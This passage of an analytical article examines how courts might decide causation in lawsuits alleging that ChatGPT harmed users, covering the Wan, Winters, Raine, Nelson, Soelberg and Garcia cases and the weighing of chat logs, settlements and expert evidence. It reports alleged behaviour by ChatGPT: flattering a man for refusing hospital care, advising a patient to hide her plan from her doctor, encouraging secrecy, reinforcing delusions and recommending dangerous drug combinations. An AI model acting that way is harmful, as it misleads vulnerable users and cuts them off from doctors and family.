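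The dizziness also kept him in the recliner, and on June 10 he had to crawl to the bathroom. He would probably have spent much of that time sitting even without ChatGPT, so his lawyers would have to show how much more he would have moved or how much sooner he would have gone to hospital.

The people around him gave conflicting advice. Several doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms in earlier years. When he had to abandon a sermon on June 8, emergency medics examined him and told him his condition appeared stable. OpenAI could use both facts to argue that he would have stayed at home anyway, or that another doctor might also have missed the clots. But his family urged him to get medical care, and his wife is a registered nurse.

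In June, Winters told ChatGPT that people in his church thought he was "crazy for not going to the hospital", and ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". He had already resisted other people's advice, which suggests that ChatGPT was not his only reason for staying at home. But if ChatGPT had also recommended the hospital, all his advisers would have agreed. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people gave up their own answers much more often when their advisers were unanimous.

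A later exchange shows the limits of ChatGPT's influence. After the emergency, ChatGPT encouraged Winters to skip the rehabilitation program his doctors had recommended. He replied that his wife was "going to make me go". The complaint cites notes by his occupational therapists, so he seems to have accepted at least some professional help. OpenAI could argue that he was able to reject ChatGPT's advice when his wife insisted, though his lawyers could reply that he did so only after nearly dying.

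Unlike Wan, Winters survived and can testify about what he would have done. His testimony may persuade a jury, but people are poor at reporting what changed their minds, and he now has a financial interest in the answer. His messages from June are better evidence because he wrote them before he knew how the illness would turn out. The hospital notes also predate the lawsuit. One doctor wrote that Winters had diagnosed himself "from the internet", while the occupational therapists named ChatGPT as a source of inaccurate or incomplete information.

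Winters's lawyers also present a graph of his ChatGPT use, marking his requests for personal advice and the disclaimers telling him to consult a professional. They say the disclaimers disappeared as he used ChatGPT more. This fits their claim that ChatGPT made him dependent, but he was also getting sicker, and sick people ask more questions about their health. The disappearance of the disclaimers is stronger evidence of what OpenAI did wrong than of what Winters would have done if they had stayed.

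Wan's parents and Winters both accuse ChatGPT of practicing medicine without a license. Tech Justice Law argues that, under California law, this violation creates a presumption that OpenAI was careless. But the same rule requires the violation to have caused the injury, so Winters would still have to prove causation, and a licensed doctor might also have told him to rest.

### Raine v. OpenAI: prior history and misuse

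Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents allege that ChatGPT became a "suicide coach" and systematically isolated Adam from the people he loved.

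The allegation that ChatGPT isolated Adam makes the case relevant to decisions with several advisers. If ChatGPT made him less likely to confide in his parents, it reduced their influence in addition to influencing him itself. To prove this, his parents would have to show that he would otherwise have told them or someone else, and that whoever he told could have kept him safe.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It made several arguments:

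- Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm.
- He had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.
- He had told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him and that they had not responded.
- ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times.

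The misuse argument doesn't address what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. A person can break a product's rules and still die because of a defect in it. A jury that accepted the argument might reduce OpenAI's share of the fault or treat the death as outside the risks the company had to guard against. The family's lawyer has replied that Adam used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

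His history of suicidal thoughts is more relevant, because it raises the chance that he would have died even without the conversations. But it could also have made harmful replies more dangerous to him than to other users. A jury would need to know how much the conversations added to his existing risk, and it could not determine that from his history alone.

The referrals could support either side. They may show that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to seek human help and that he didn't take it, so one more referral might have changed nothing. But a referral followed by more harmful conversation is different from one that ends the conversation. Jurors would need to read what came before and after each of the 100 referrals to judge what a careful assistant would have achieved.

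### Crimes committed by users

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known his plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him.

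These arguments mainly concern duty and foreseeability, so a ruling for or against OpenAI on them would not establish whether ChatGPT changed what the gunman did. The plaintiff could make two causal claims, which need different evidence. To show that encouragement caused the attack, she would need evidence that the gunman was undecided before the conversations. To show that a warning would have prevented it, she would need evidence of what the police or the university would have done with the information. This second claim could hold even if the gunman had already decided to attack.

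Families of the victims of another mass shooting have sued OpenAI, with evidence that the company knew more. Edelson (2026), a law firm representing plaintiffs against the company, alleges that OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about the shooter. The company deactivated the shooter's account, but the shooter allegedly opened another and continued the conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologized.

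If the allegations are true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen any danger. The families would still have to prove that the police would have acted in time. Officers might have searched the shooter's home or decided that the messages did not justify any action. An apology is not evidence of what they would have done, but police witnesses could describe their usual practice, and records of similar warnings could show how often officers intervened.

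### An overdose and two mental illnesses

In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a dangerous combination of substances on the day he overdosed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). If the messages show this, the family can connect the advice to what Nelson took more directly than Winters can connect ChatGPT's advice to his clots.

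But Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death* reports that ChatGPT had also told Nelson some combinations could be dangerous, though it described a benefit of one of the drugs and never urged him to get medical attention. One of the family's lawyers, quoted by Tech Justice Law, says ChatGPT gave no basic warning that the combination could be fatal. Both accounts may be accurate, because a warning that something is dangerous is weaker than a warning that it can kill. OpenAI could argue that Nelson knew the risk and accepted it, and his family could reply that he accepted it because ChatGPT made it seem manageable.

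The toxicology report attributed his death to a mixture that included a substance that wasn't in the recommendation Bloomberg Law describes. The recommendation can still be a but-for cause if he would have survived without the recommended combination, even if the other substance was also necessary. The claim would be much weaker if he would have taken a fatal mixture without any advice.

Two other suits involve mental illness. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Hagens Berman, the estate's law firm, says that ChatGPT also failed to recognize signs of illness or encourage him to get professional help. As in Winters's case, part of the alleged harm is that no expert got involved. The estate would have to show that he would have accepted help and that treatment would have worked in time, which would be hard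 to show if he was already delusional.

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 suit by a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged the attempt. OpenAI could argue that his illness caused the attempt, but the illness and the conversations may both have been necessary for it to happen. His medical records from before he used ChatGPT could help separate their effects. Similar episodes without a suicide attempt would support his claim, whereas earlier attempts would support OpenAI's argument.

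### What the evidence can show

Chat logs are the main evidence in most of these cases. Lawyers often present counts from them, which are easy to misread. Charbel Habib is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Mathias also wrote about a "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. The shared vocabulary suggests that the conversations affected how he thought, but if Mathias introduced the words, the repetition may show ChatGPT adapting to him.

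A log also leaves out what people said elsewhere. Wan's log may show what she planned to tell her doctor, but the doctor's notes would be better evidence of what she said. If the doctor noted that she was taking the medicine normally, that would support the claim that she concealed the plan. If the doctor knew she was reducing the dose, the doctor's response becomes part of the explanation for her death.

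Doctors, relatives and friends can testify about what the user was like before the conversations. Their evidence is strongest when it describes something specific, such as an earlier occasion when Wan disliked a side effect and called her doctor. A relative's opinion that she "would never have stopped" is weaker, particularly if that relative is suing. Family members may also have known little about the user's plans, and plaintiffs in several of these cases allege that ChatGPT encouraged secrecy.

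In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A plaintiff can use this figure to argue that OpenAI should have expected conversations like Adam Raine's. But the figure doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made those people safer or put them in more danger, because many of them may already have been in crisis when they opened ChatGPT.

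Internal tests would be more useful. If OpenAI had randomly given some users a stronger safety response, the difference in how often the two groups contacted a crisis service would estimate that response's average effect. Lawyers could also ask the company to run a user's messages through a more careful model to show what a careful assistant might have written. A court would also need to know how the user would have replied, which this test would not show, and after a few messages the simulated conversation would no longer match the real one.

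Expert witnesses can help most with the link between the decision and the harm. A neurologist can estimate how much stopping a medicine raises the risk of death, and a lung specialist can estimate when Winters's clots formed. An expert on persuasion would have much less evidence to use. The closest field experiment, by Chen and colleagues in Sichuan, studied mostly single questions before a hospital appointment. Wan asked about her concerns more than 150 times, and nobody has randomly assigned patients to weeks of advice like that. An expert who gave an exact probability that Wan would have continued her medicine without that advice would go far beyond the data.

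### What courts have decided so far

Several courts have issued rulings in these cases, but the ones in the table did not decide whether a chatbot caused the harm.

| Case | Ruling | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed | Whether the family could prove its allegations, which the judge had to assume were true |
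| Coordinated California cases against OpenAI | In early 2026 a judge grouped them in one proceeding | Every question about liability |
| Soelberg estate's federal suit | In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss it because of a related state case | Whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths |

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. Her lawyers only had to describe a plausible connection between the chatbot and his death to get her lawsuit past the first stage. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the connection was real.

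A settlement is weak evidence about causation. Suppose a company thinks it has a 30% chance of losing a $20 million verdict. On average, it would save money by settling for any amount below $6 million plus its trial costs. It might pay even more to avoid publicity or keep internal documents private. A family suing over a relative's death might accept less to avoid reliving the death in court. Both sides could therefore settle whether they thought causation was likely or unlikely.

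The California proceeding includes the Raine case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge could take over. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

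Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the court found common questions of law and fact. The families could therefore share evidence about how OpenAI designed GPT-4o and what the company knew about its dangers, but whether it changed a particular person's decision must be answered separately for each case. As in the Lipitor litigation, each plaintiff would still have to prove that the product caused their own harm, even with evidence that it can cause harm.

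The number of suits is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in October. A larger number of complaints does not by itself make causation more likely in any one case, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who come to harm for other reasons. The complaints could help show causation if the same unusual sequence appeared in many of them, such as ChatGPT advising patients to hide something from their doctors shortly before the patients were hurt.

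### The best argument on each side

The plaintiffs' best argument is that the harmful advice was specific, repeated and close in time to the decision. Wan allegedly received a personal plan, reassurance when she had doubts and advice about what not to tell her doctor, whereas a person who reads one bad article about a medicine may forget it. Her parents need to show that she would more likely than not have lived if ChatGPT had responded carefully, but they don't have to prove that it was the only cause or even the main one. A careful response could have saved her at any of the points where she hesitated.

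OpenAI's best argument is that the conversations arose from the users' own problems and intentions. Wan wanted to speak more fluently, Winters distrusted doctors who had dismissed him, and Adam Raine had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT. The company can also point out that lawyers choose these cases because somebody came to harm. Other users may have had similar conversations and then called a doctor, but the complaints would not include them.

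That second point is a good reason not to estimate ChatGPT's average influence from lawsuits, but it is a weaker answer to an individual claim. Even if 99 out of 100 similar users had called a doctor, the remaining user might have stopped a medicine only because of the advice. OpenAI's argument from the user's intentions is stronger, but it depends on how settled those intentions were. Wan's 158 questions suggest that hers were not, so the most valuable evidence may be what she wrote in the days before she first asked ChatGPT for a plan.
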